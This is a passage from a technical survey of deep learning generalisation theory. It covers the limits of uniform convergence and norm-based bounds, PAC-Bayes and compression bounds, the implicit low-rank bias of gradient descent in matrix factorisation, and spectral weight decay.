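All these bounds rest on uniform convergence, meaning they guarantee a small gap between training and test error for every model in some class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which this approach fails whichever class is chosen.

Each input combines a weak signal, which points in opposite directions for positive and negative labels, with random noise unrelated to the label. The noise is spread over many dimensions and has a squared length of 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions. The table gives the classifier's score in favour of the correct label.

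| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4, correct |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36, correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

The classifier has stored the noise of its training examples. This does no harm on new examples, whose noise is almost perpendicular to the stored noise. But if we reverse the noise in the whole training set, the classifier gets every example wrong.

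The noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform bound holds with high probability, so it may fail on some training sets, at most a quarter of them in the theorem. To stay well below 1, it would have to fail on one set from nearly every mirrored pair, which is almost half of all sets. The bound must therefore cover some data set on which a classifier with almost no test error is always wrong, so it has to be close to 1. This remains true if the class contains only classifiers that the training method produces and that predict well.

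With m examples, the weight vector has a length of about 6√m, the inputs have a length of about 5.66, and the margin is about 36. The usual complexity term in a norm bound is the weight vector's length times the input length, divided by the product of the margin and √m. Here it is 6 × 5.66 / 36, or about 0.94, regardless of the number of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter saw similar behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points.

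The theorem applies only to bounds that limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, as existing techniques do. It also does not rule out that such bounds could work for networks trained with weight decay or another explicit penalty.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained model. The generalisation gap then splits into the stand-in's own gap, the difference between the two models' test errors, and the difference between their training errors. In linear regression with noisy labels, the stand-in is the smallest-norm perfect fit to the same data with the label noise removed. Uniform convergence bounds the stand-in's own gap, and separate calculations cover the other two parts. They also proved that a uniform bound fails for the original model in this problem,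 so by their account uniform convergence explains only part of the gap.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou, Srebro and colleagues, 2021) instead restricts the class to models that fit the observed training data perfectly, which removes the reversed data set from consideration. For linear regression with Gaussian data, a bound based on the Euclidean norm then correctly predicts when a perfect fit to noisy data is harmless, which is a success for norms in a linear model. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) concludes that the replies need either a stand-in or a restricted problem, and that neither has been carried over to the networks people train.

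### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no bound computed only from the training set, the trained network and the class it comes from can be accurate for large networks in general. A better norm or a more careful proof therefore cannot make a bound of this kind accurate in general.

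Suppose a class of networks can fit any two-way labelling of a set of equally likely inputs, and the training set contains half of them. A trained network fits every training label. If it also matches the true labels of the unseen half, its error over all the inputs is 0. If those labels are unrelated to its answers, it gets half of them wrong, and its error is 1/4. The bound is computed from the same network and training set in both cases, so it must give the same number. The best compromise is 1/8, which is off by 1/8 either way.

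More generally, the theorem shows that if the training set is at most half as large as the largest set the class can label in every possible way, any estimate of the error is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of training method and data source.

Bounds that use knowledge of the training method have another limitation. Some networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn many parity functions, in which the label depends on whether a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. If a method learns enough of these functions, no bound can estimate its error to within 1/4 on every data source. For a similar problem with 11 labels, no bound can estimate the error to within 0.45 on every data source.

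Gastpar and colleagues believe their first theorem covers the spectral-norm, Frobenius-norm and path-norm bounds, but acknowledge that other researchers read it differently. The theorem means that any proof that a bound is accurate has to assume something about the data or the training method, and most published bounds make no such assumption. Norm bounds can still be true, and one could still be accurate for photographs.

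### Small changes in training, large changes in the norm

The path norm performed best of the norms in the large comparisons, so Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis made it their main test case in *Position* (October 2025, revised 2026). They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and changed only the optimiser (Adam was one) or the learning rate.

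| Optimiser and learning rate | Size of the path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Does not move in one direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error was similar in all three cases. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not help, because the corrected norm changed with the raw one.

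In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues found that norms are higher after training on random labels. Zhang and Louis found that this trend can reverse when the learning rate changes. They trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 images with stochastic gradient descent and made a growing share of the labels wrong. At a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm started near zero and rose with the share of wrong labels. At a learning rate of 0.001, it lay between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the share grew.

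After the network had fitted all its training data, the path norm kept rising under Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 but slowly fell under stochastic gradient descent.

The typical case is milder than these. Zhang and Louis also trained three architectures on two data sets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds, then compared runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The median ratio between two runs was about 1.2 for the margin, 2.9 for the path norm, 4 for the distance from the starting weights and 10²⁸ for the product of the spectral norms. A product over many layers magnifies small differences. For example, if every layer's norm rises by 10%, the product over 50 layers rises 117-fold. The parameter count did not change between runs, but Zhang and Louis point out that stability alone does not make a measure useful.

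### Why the norms move

Zhang and Louis draw one explanation from linear regression. They consider a model with more weights than examples, trained by a method that picks the perfect fit with the smallest p-norm, where p is above 1 and at most 2. They show that as examples accumulate, the r-norm of this fit keeps changing in one direction if r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is above it.

For example, take r = 1, the sum of absolute weights. If the method favours a small 2-norm, the threshold is 2 and the sum keeps changing. If it favours a small 1.2-norm, the threshold is 0.4 and the sum levels off. The same measure on the same data follows two different curves because the implicit bias differs. By analogy, changing the optimiser may shift the implicit bias in deep networks, but nobody has derived this for ResNet-50.

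Their other explanation is the theorem that a different training schedule can inflate the weights of a normalised network without changing its function. In such a network, multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c. Changing the larger weights by the same proportion takes a step c times larger, so the learning rate must be c² times larger. The schedule therefore raises the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to match. If the weights grow by 0.05% per step relative to the ordinary run, they are about 22,000 times larger after 20,000 steps.

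In a test on MNIST, this schedule raised the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. The trace norm of a layer's weights grows in proportion to the weights, so it would fail in the same way. The theorem is weaker evidence against measures computed after converting a network into an equivalent one without batch normalisation, as Neyshabur and colleagues did in 2017, because the conversion divides out the scale of the weights.

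Zhang and Louis agree that optimisers affect how well a network predicts and that a good measure should reflect this. They object to measures that change a great deal when the predictions do not.

### Measuring functions instead of weights

The measure they prefer ignores the trained weights. Draw a network's weights at random and ask how likely it is to label the whole training set correctly. Call this probability P. A PAC-Bayes theorem from earlier work by Valle-Pérez and Louis covers a function drawn at random from those that fit n training examples with two possible labels. With high probability, its test error ε satisfies

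−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1)

Here δ and γ are the allowed chances that the bound fails, over the choice of the training set and of the function respectively. With 10,000 examples and both chances set to 1%, the bound on the test error is 13% if P is 2 to the power of −2,000. As a check, the bound for random labels is 50%, the same as guessing. This is because there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible labellings, so the average probability of hitting a given one is 2 to the power of −10,000.

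The probability is far too small to estimate by sampling networks, so Zhang and Louis approximate it using the network's infinitely wide limit, a Gaussian process. The resulting bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty and rose as labels became noisier. A widely used PAC-Bayes measure based on the norm of the weights did not distinguish between the three data sets.

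They also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Shuffling every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, and the bound stayed at 0.142, with a test error of about 3%. Shuffling the training and test images differently destroys the pattern, and the bound rose to 0.532. In that test, the path norm ranged from about 0.1 to 6.6 depending on the optimiser and stopping rule.

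The method attributes the preference for simple functions to the architecture, before any training, which is close to Wilson's view that good solutions are common among those that fit. It is stable because it leaves training out, but it therefore gives the same value for every optimiser and learning rate and cannot explain why one training recipe beats another. A Gaussian process also does not learn features, and finite networks often gain their advantage by doing so. The guarantee applies to a randomly drawn function, not to the trained network. Zhang and Louis use the bound as a standard of comparison and do not present it as a full explanation.

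### Bounds that give usable numbers

Some error bounds for deep networks are well below the error rate of random guessing. The best-known early example is the PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy optimised numerically in 2017, using a separate noise level for each weight.

The bound improves on parameter counting because many weights do not need to be precise. Each weight adds its share of the distance between the distributions before and after training. Suppose the initial distribution has a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.005 if it tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 1, but about 4.1 if it tolerates only 0.01. In a network with a million such weights, of which 1,000 must be precise, the total is about 9,100. With 50,000 examples, that limits the generalisation gap to about 30 percentage points, whereas the parameter count alone gives no guarantee. The guarantee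 applies to the network with noise added to its weights, which may predict slightly worse than the original.

Compression bounds replace the noise with a short description of the network. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks within a small number of directions in weight space, such as 3,500, and rounded the result to a few bits. Wilson's 16.6% figure for test error on CIFAR-10 comes from this line of work. In 2023 and 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended it to language models, beginning with one the size of the smallest GPT-2. Those guarantees beat random guessing of the next token, which is a low standard with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from.

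Lotfi and colleagues argued that their 2022 bounds were tight enough to explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis analysed the separate terms of these bounds and disagreed. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose until it was close to its test error. Much of the bound was therefore training error, and little was a complexity penalty. The complexity term hardly changed with the number of examples, and this was equally true for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

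On this evidence, the bounds certify a compressed network, whose small gap between training and test error is unsurprising because it has little room to memorise anything. They do not explain why the original network, which fits its training data almost perfectly, also predicts well. That such a small description can predict well on real images does show that the data have simple solutions, but not whether ordinary training succeeds by finding them.

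A test set gives a far better guarantee on a network's error than a bound computed from the training data. With 10,000 held-out images, the true error is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured error with 99% probability, for any network and any training method. A bound computed from the training data is therefore worth having only if it identifies what makes a network predict well, and neither the norms nor the compressed sizes have yet done this for deep networks.

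## Does gradient descent prefer a low trace norm without being told?

The 2014 analogy with matrix factorisation holds only if gradient descent finds low-norm solutions without a penalty. This is easiest to test in matrix factorisation itself, where we can compute the solution with the lowest trace norm and compare. Gradient descent often ends close to that solution, but in some problems it tends towards low rank even when this makes the trace norm much larger.

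### The 2017 conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth, Neyshabur, Srebro and colleagues studied how to recover an unknown matrix X from a few measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of X, with the weights given by a known measurement matrix. In matrix completion, each measurement is a single entry of X. They assumed that X is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace norm is the sum of its diagonal entries.

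They wrote X as UUᵀ and ran gradient descent on the entries of U to reduce the squared error. In the main case U is as large as X, so the factorisation puts no limit on the rank, and infinitely many matrices fit the measurements perfectly. They conjectured that gradient descent with small enough steps, started close enough to zero, reaches the fit with the lowest trace norm.

The formal version of the conjecture uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The flow starts from α times a fixed full-rank matrix and runs until it converges. The conjecture is that if the final matrix approaches a limit as α shrinks to zero, and this limit fits the measurements, then no other matrix that fits them has a lower trace norm.

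In the main experiment, X was a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2, and there were 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 independent entries, so the measurements alone are far too few to determine it. Gradient descent on X itself fitted the measurements but reconstructed the matrix poorly. Gradient descent on U, started with a Frobenius norm of 0.0001, reconstructed it well, with a trace norm almost indistinguishable from the lowest possible. Even with 25 measurements, too few to recover a rank-2 matrix, gradient descent on U still tended towards a low trace norm.

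Gunasekar and colleagues also tested 3 by 3 matrices with four known entries, trying every combination of ten values between −1 and 1. This gave 150,000 cases before they removed those with no valid completion. When gradient descent began from small starting points, the trace norm of the solution never exceeded the minimum by more than numerical error could explain, but it often did when the starting norm was 1.

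They then tried 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens, with 943 users and 1,682 films.

| Method | Trace norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest trace norm that fits the ratings | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors, from near zero | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the table itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gradient descent on the factors ended with a trace norm 6% above the minimum and a lower test error than the minimum-norm solution. Some of the simulations showed a similar gap. Gunasekar and colleagues gave three possible reasons: the starting point was not close enough to zero, the numerical methods were inexact, or the conjecture was too strong.

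### A proof for measurements that commute

A problem with two unknown numbers shows why it matters that gradient descent acts on factors. Suppose we know only that x₁ and x₂ are not negative and that x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. Gradient descent on x₁ and x₂ from zero changes x₂ twice as fast as x₁ and stops at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.8. This solution has the smallest sum of squares, but the one with the smallest sum is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

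Now suppose x₁ = u₁² and x₂ = u₂², with gradient flow run on u₁ and u₂. Each u changes in proportion to its own size, so x₁ and x₂ grow exponentially, with an exponent twice as large for x₂. If x₁ and x₂ both start at α, then x₂ = x₁²/α throughout training. Combining this with x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 gives the end point.

| Starting value α | Final x₁ | Final x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
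| 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.951 | 1.049 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

If x₁ and x₂ are the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix, their sum is its trace norm. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture whenever the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Such matrices share their eigenvectors, so the problem splits into separate numbers, as in the example. The proof assumes that the descent starts from α times the identity matrix.

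1. Throughout training, X = α exp(2S), where S is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. Each eigenvalue of X is therefore α × e^(2q), where q is the matching eigenvalue of S.
2. As α shrinks, an eigenvalue of X can stay positive only if q is close to ½ ln(1/α). For an eigenvalue that goes to zero, q can be smaller than this but not larger.
3. Divide S by ½ ln(1/α) and let α go to zero. The result is a matrix M that is still a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. Its eigenvalues are at most 1, and they equal 1 wherever X has a positive eigenvalue.
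4. Multiply the matching entries of M and X and add up the products. The total is the trace norm of X. For any other valid fit, the total is at most that fit's trace norm. But the two totals are equal, because M combines measurements on which all fits agree. No other fit can therefore have a lower trace norm than X.

The assumption rules out most matrix completion problems, because measurements of two different entries in the same row do not commute. When measurements do not commute, the order in which the errors shrink affects the path, and X need not keep the form in step 1. Gunasekar and colleagues expected these departures to become negligible as the starting point approaches zero. Their simulations supported this, but they had no proof.

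### Deeper factorisations

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, used three or four factors instead of two, which is the same as training a deeper linear network. They completed random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, with factors large enough to allow any rank. Every depth recovered the matrix when many entries were revealed, but three or four factors gave much more accurate results than two when few were revealed.

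They also compared these solutions with the lowest trace norm fit. When few entries were observed, gradient descent at every depth, including two factors, gave a higher trace norm, a lower effective rank and a smaller reconstruction error. Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each divided by their sum. It is 2 for two equal singular values and close to 1 when one singular value dominates.

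This suggests that gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions, and reaches the lowest trace norm when the lowest-rank solution also has the lowest trace norm. With many observed entries the two solutions usually coincide, as in the recovery theorems for matrix completion. A 2018 proof supports the conjecture when there are enough well-behaved measurements, but Arora and colleagues point out that it covers only cases where the two solutions coincide. The proof therefore cannot show whether gradient descent prefers low trace norm or low rank.

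Arora and colleagues extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of factors. By that theory depth should make no difference, which contradicts their experiments. The extension also rules out the natural guess that gradient descent without a penalty minimises the Schatten quasi-norm, with p = 2 divided by the number of layers, that explicit weight decay penalises in a deep linear network.

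In their counterexample, gradient descent reaches the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. The matrix still fits the measurements if a small number ε is added to entries (1,2) and (2,1). This changes the two nonzero singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε, so the trace norm stays at 2 but every Schatten quasi-norm with p below 1 falls. Gradient descent does not make this change at any depth, whereas weight decay on a deep enough network would.

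To explain the effect of depth, they worked out how fast each singular value σ of the product changes under gradient flow. With N factors,

rate of change of σ = N × σ^(2 − 2/N) × pull

where the pull measures how quickly the loss would fall if that singular value grew. The formula assumes a balanced start, in which neighbouring factors have matching sizes, and this holds approximately for small random weights. With one factor the exponent is 0 and size has no effect on speed. With more factors, small singular values move slowly and large ones quickly.

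Suppose two singular values both start at 0.001, their singular vectors stay fixed, and the pull on one is always 10% weaker than the pull on the other. The table shows the size of the more weakly pulled value when the other reaches 1.

| Number of factors | Singular value with the weaker pull |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.06 |

With two factors, a smaller initialisation also widens the difference, and the second value reaches only 0.25 when starting from 0.000001. Arora and colleagues saw the same pattern in training, where a smaller initialisation pushed two-factor solutions towards lower rank but made no visible difference with three factors. They suspected that no single norm could describe this behaviour. They also noted that, with three or more factors, the product matrix cannot follow the same path as gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty.

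### An example where every norm grows

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) studies a 2 by 2 matrix whose two off-diagonal entries are 1 and whose lower right entry is 0. The upper left entry, t, is unknown, and every value of t fits the data.

The determinant is t × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so the product of the singular values is 1. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries, t² + 2. The square of their sum is therefore t² + 2 + 2, and the trace norm is √(t² + 4).

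| t | Singular values | Trace norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Every Schatten norm and quasi-norm is lowest at t = 0, and minimising any other norm also keeps t within a bounded range. Minimising effective rank instead makes t as large as possible, because the effective rank falls towards 1 as t grows.

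Gradient flow can make the upper left entry t grow without limit. Under the conditions of the theorem, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign, because a singular value shrinks more slowly as it nears zero and cannot reach it in finite time. If the determinant starts positive, t times the lower right entry must therefore stay larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries. Fitting the data requires the off-diagonal entries to approach 1 and the lower right entry to approach 0, so t must grow. When the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the lower right entry is 0.01, t must be above 100.

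Razin and Cohen proved that any norm or quasi-norm of the product is at least a constant divided by the square root of the loss, minus another constant. They also proved that the effective rank approaches 1 as the loss approaches zero. The theorem requires:

- at least two factors, with hidden layers at least two units wide
- gradient flow from a balanced start
- a positive determinant at the start.

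A random start meets the last condition with probability at least one half. For the usual distributions it is exactly one half, because flipping the sign of one row reverses the sign of the determinant and gives an equally likely matrix. Starting closer to zero doesn't change the sign, so it doesn't raise this probability. The theorem does not cover the other starts.

It also doesn't prove that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved this separately for two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and relied on experiments for other cases. In those experiments t grew as the loss fell, as predicted, but each run eventually moved away from the predicted curve. Smaller steps, smaller initial values and greater depth all strengthened the growth, and the largest change came from using three factors instead of two.

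The example does not strictly refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumes that the solution approaches a finite limit. But Razin and Cohen showed that the problem remains when the known zero is changed slightly. If it is 0.1 instead, the lowest trace norm is 2, at t = 0.1. If the determinant starts positive, any finite end point that fits the known entries must have 0.1 × t − 1 ≥ 0, so t is at least 10 and the trace norm is at least 10.1.

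A bias towards low rank is not always better than a bias towards low trace norm. If the example were part of a table of ratings, gradient descent would predict an enormous rating where minimising the trace norm would predict 0.

### A solution with 50 times the trace norm

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) constructs a counterexample that does meet the terms of the conjecture. The problem is to complete a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix with no negative eigenvalues, where question marks show the unknown entries.

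| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | ? | 1 | 100 |
| Row 2 | ? | ? | 100 | ? |
| Row 3 | 1 | 100 | ? | ? |
| Row 4 | 100 | ? | ? | ? |

In such a matrix, the product of two diagonal entries is at least the square of the off-diagonal entry that links them. Since the entry in row 1, column 4 is 100, the first and fourth diagonal entries add up to at least 200. The second and third do too, because the entry in row 2, column 3 is also 100. The trace norm is therefore at least 400. Setting every diagonal entry to 100 and the remaining unknown entries to 1 gives a matrix of rank 2 with a trace norm of exactly 400.

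A rank-one solution has the form vvᵀ, where v is a list of four numbers. The choice v = (1, 100, 1, 100) fits the known entries and gives diagonal entries of 1, 10,000, 1 and 10,000, for a trace norm of 20,002. No other rank-one solution has a lower trace norm. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to this matrix as the starting point shrinks to zero, so the conjecture is false in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also describes the universal version as false.

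The example depends heavily on how close to zero training starts. Near zero, U grows along the eigenvectors of the matrix of known entries, with zeros in the unknown positions. The two fastest growth rates are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the leading direction must grow by a factor of about 10^100 to become ten times larger than the next. Nobody starts training that close to zero. If the 100 in the example were 2, growth of a few hundredfold would be enough, but the two trace norms would be 10 and 8. The conjecture can therefore be false in the limit and still be a fair approximation for many ordinary problems and starting points.

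### Learning one rank at a time

Li and colleagues proposed that gradient flow from near zero behaves like an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. Starting near zero, the algorithm first looks for the best fit among rank-1 matrices. If the result is not a global minimum of the loss, it adds a small new column to U, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and continues with rank 2. It stops at the first rank where it reaches a global minimum.

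The behaviour is easiest to calculate when we know the whole target matrix. Suppose its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and X starts at α times the identity. For each eigenvalue μ of the target, the corresponding eigenvalue of X stays close to zero until a time of about ln(1/α)/(2μ), then rises quickly to μ. With α = 0.000001, the larger eigenvalue rises at about time 2.3 and the smaller one at about time 6.9. At time 4.6, X has eigenvalues of 3.00 and 0.01, so it is almost exactly the best rank-1 approximation of the target.

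A trace norm penalty strong enough to reduce the smaller eigenvalue to 0.01 would also lower the larger one to 2.01. Gradient descent that stops at time 4.6 leaves the larger eigenvalue intact.

For general problems, Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow matches the first phase of the greedy algorithm as the starting weights shrink to zero, provided that one direction initially grows faster than all the others. If this rank-1 phase ends at a global minimum, gradient flow ends there too. Their result for later phases assumes that the path approaches each intermediate solution in a suitable way, which they expect to hold in general. In tests on 20 by 20 matrices of rank 3 with 30% of entries known, gradient descent followed the greedy algorithm more closely as the starting weights shrank.

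They also proved that the size of the starting weights matters less in deeper networks. With three or more factors, the training path converges to the greedy path much faster as the starting weights shrink, although the proof covers only the early part of training from a multiple of the identity matrix. Low-rank behaviour is therefore more likely at the starting sizes people use.

*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that followed all the phases of gradient descent until it reached the target rank. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, between jumps, a linear network with one hidden layer makes the same predictions as a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps the largest singular values and drops the rest. The wait before each jump grows with the logarithm of one over the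 starting size, but the duration of the jump does not depend on the starting size.

A stepwise search through low ranks does not always find the lowest rank. Suppose we know only the diagonal entries of a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix, 2 and 1. Setting the other two entries to √2 gives a matrix of rank 1, but gradient flow started from a multiple of the identity leaves them at zero and ends with rank 2. Each row of U grows to fit its own diagonal entry independently, so the data do not determine how the rows relate. All positive semidefinite completions have a trace norm of 3, so minimising the trace norm does not determine a solution either.

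*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) reports extensive experiments in which the bias of gradient descent depended on the connectivity of the known entries, roughly whether shared rows and columns link them all together. So neither the lowest trace norm nor the lowest rank fully describes this bias, even for two factors.

### Does the low-rank phase survive noise?

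Real data are noisy, so a low-rank phase is of little use if a small change to the target removes it. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (Wang and Chou, 2026) studies gradient descent with finite steps when the target matrix contains random symmetric noise. It defines a low-rank interval as the period when the effective rank of the product of the factors is close to that of the target's best rank-L approximation. Effective rank here is the trace norm divided by the spectral norm.

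Without noise, a low-rank interval exists if the L-th eigenvalue is sufficiently larger than the next one and the initialisation and step size are small enough. Wang and Chou proved that the interval survives limited noise, and they bounded how far its two ends move. Noise can shift each eigenvalue by at most the spectral norm of the noise. In the example with eigenvalues 3 and 1, noise with a spectral norm of 0.5 could change them to 2.5 and 1.5. The rank-1 phase would then last from about time 2.8 to 4.6, instead of from 2.3 to 6.9.

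These results require a gap between eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues fall gradually, as they would with many weak factors, there may be no clear low-rank phase. The theorems also assume that training uses every entry of the noisy target, so they cover removing noise from a matrix but not predicting missing entries.

### Networks with nonlinear layers

Razin and Cohen tested whether the low-rank account applies beyond linear networks by studying tensors. These are arrays with more than two dimensions, such as a table of ratings by user, film and month. A rank-one tensor is a product of one list of numbers for each dimension, and the rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. When they used gradient descent from near zero to fit a tensor as a sum of many rank-one tensors, the solutions tended to have low rank without any penalty.

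Fitting a tensor in this way is equivalent to training a kind of convolutional network that multiplies hidden values together instead of applying ReLUs. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, analysed the training dynamics of such networks, including deeper ones, and proved a bias towards low rank, where the definition of rank depends on the architecture. He also found that predictors of extremely low rank can fit standard image data sets. A good bias should suit real data, so low rank would be a poor explanation if images needed high rank.

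These results are for networks with polynomial nonlinearities and do not automatically carry over to ReLUs. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds that training first escapes from zero along a path of nearly low rank. It conjectures that training then moves through solutions of increasing bottleneck rank, the measure that Jacot found for weight decay in very deep networks.

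*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) finds similar steps in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer when the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. From a small initialisation, the network learns those directions one at a time, in order of how strongly they correlate with the label. These correlations must be well separated in strength, and the result covers only a particular class of such labels.

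All of this theory relies on small initial weights. Li and colleagues note that large enough initial weights can put a network in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely change relative to their size, and that this can reduce test accuracy. The hidden weights of the very wide networks of 2018 hardly moved from their initial values, so these networks were closer to the lazy regime than to a search through low-rank solutions.

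### Estimating the bias in trained networks

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures the implicit bias of a trained network directly, using a method called gradient matching. If the trained weights minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty, the gradients of the loss and the penalty must cancel at those weights. One can therefore compute the gradient of the loss, choose a type of penalty, and find the penalty strength that best cancels that gradient.

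Suppose a trained model has weights 2 and −1, and the loss gradient there is −0.2 and 0.1. A penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights has gradient 2λ and −λ, which cancels the loss gradient exactly when λ = 0.1. In a real network the two gradients don't fully cancel, and the size of the remainder measures how much of the loss gradient the penalty doesn't account for.

Rudoler and colleagues first trained ReLU networks with known penalties on absolute and squared weights. Their method recovered the penalty strengths accurately unless they were very small or very large. In linear regression, it also recovered the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. But it needed data from several training runs to recover the full penalty, since a single run gives only one equation per weight.

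They then used the method on networks trained on MNIST with dropout, which many people interpret as a penalty on squared weights. That penalty explained only a small share of the gradient, and retraining the networks with the estimated penalty instead of dropout did not give the same test performance. A single weight decay strength is therefore a poor summary of what dropout does in a deep nonlinear network.

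Their main experiments did not test a trace norm penalty, and gradient matching would miss the bias in the 2017 conjecture. The method detects a penalty when training departs from the gradient of the loss, or when that gradient is still nonzero at the end of training. Gradient flow on a factorisation follows the loss gradient exactly and stops when that gradient reaches zero. The bias comes entirely from the factorisation and the starting point, so the method would estimate a penalty of zero even in a problem where training finds the lowest possible trace norm.

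## What happens when a trace norm penalty is added to a network's training?

Gradient descent does not reliably find a low trace norm on its own, so the direct way to test its effect is to add the penalty. Researchers have mostly penalised the weight matrix of each layer, usually to make the network easier to compress. The penalty could also stop a network from memorising wrong labels, or lower its error on new data when the labels are right. The evidence that it helps compression is much stronger than the evidence that it improves predictions.

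### Penalising each layer's weights

The exact method soft-thresholds the singular values of each matrix after every training step. This requires a singular value decomposition, whose computing time grows with the cube of the matrix's size, and a language model has many large matrices and trains for tens of thousands of steps. Alvarez and Salzmann (2017), in *Compression-aware Training of Deep Networks*, therefore thresholded the singular values only periodically. Their networks were much more compact than those from the best compression methods of the time, and at least as accurate.

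Andriianov and colleagues replaced the decomposition with an approximation that takes little compute, so they could apply their "spectral weight decay" at every step. Let W be a layer's weights, η the learning rate, λ the decay strength, and Δ the direction the optimiser (usually Adam) computes from the loss alone.

1. Take the optimiser's step, which gives Z = W − ηΔ.
2. Write Z as PSQᵀ, where S holds the singular values, and compute the polar factor PQᵀ. This matrix has the same singular directions as Z, but all its singular values are 1.
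3. Set the new weights to Z − ηλPQᵀ.

The result equals P(S − ηλI)Qᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, so the update subtracts ηλ from every singular value. Ordinary weight decay sets the new weights to Z − ηλW, which shrinks all the singular values by roughly the same proportion. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.7, spectral weight decay reduces a singular value of 10 by 0.007% and a singular value of 0.01 by 7%, while ordinary weight decay reduces both by about 0.07%.

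Matrix multiplications alone can approximate the polar factor. The simplest scheme scales Z so that no singular value exceeds 1, takes the result as X, and then repeatedly replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. Each step keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Andriianov and colleagues run five rounds of a faster polynomial of this kind.

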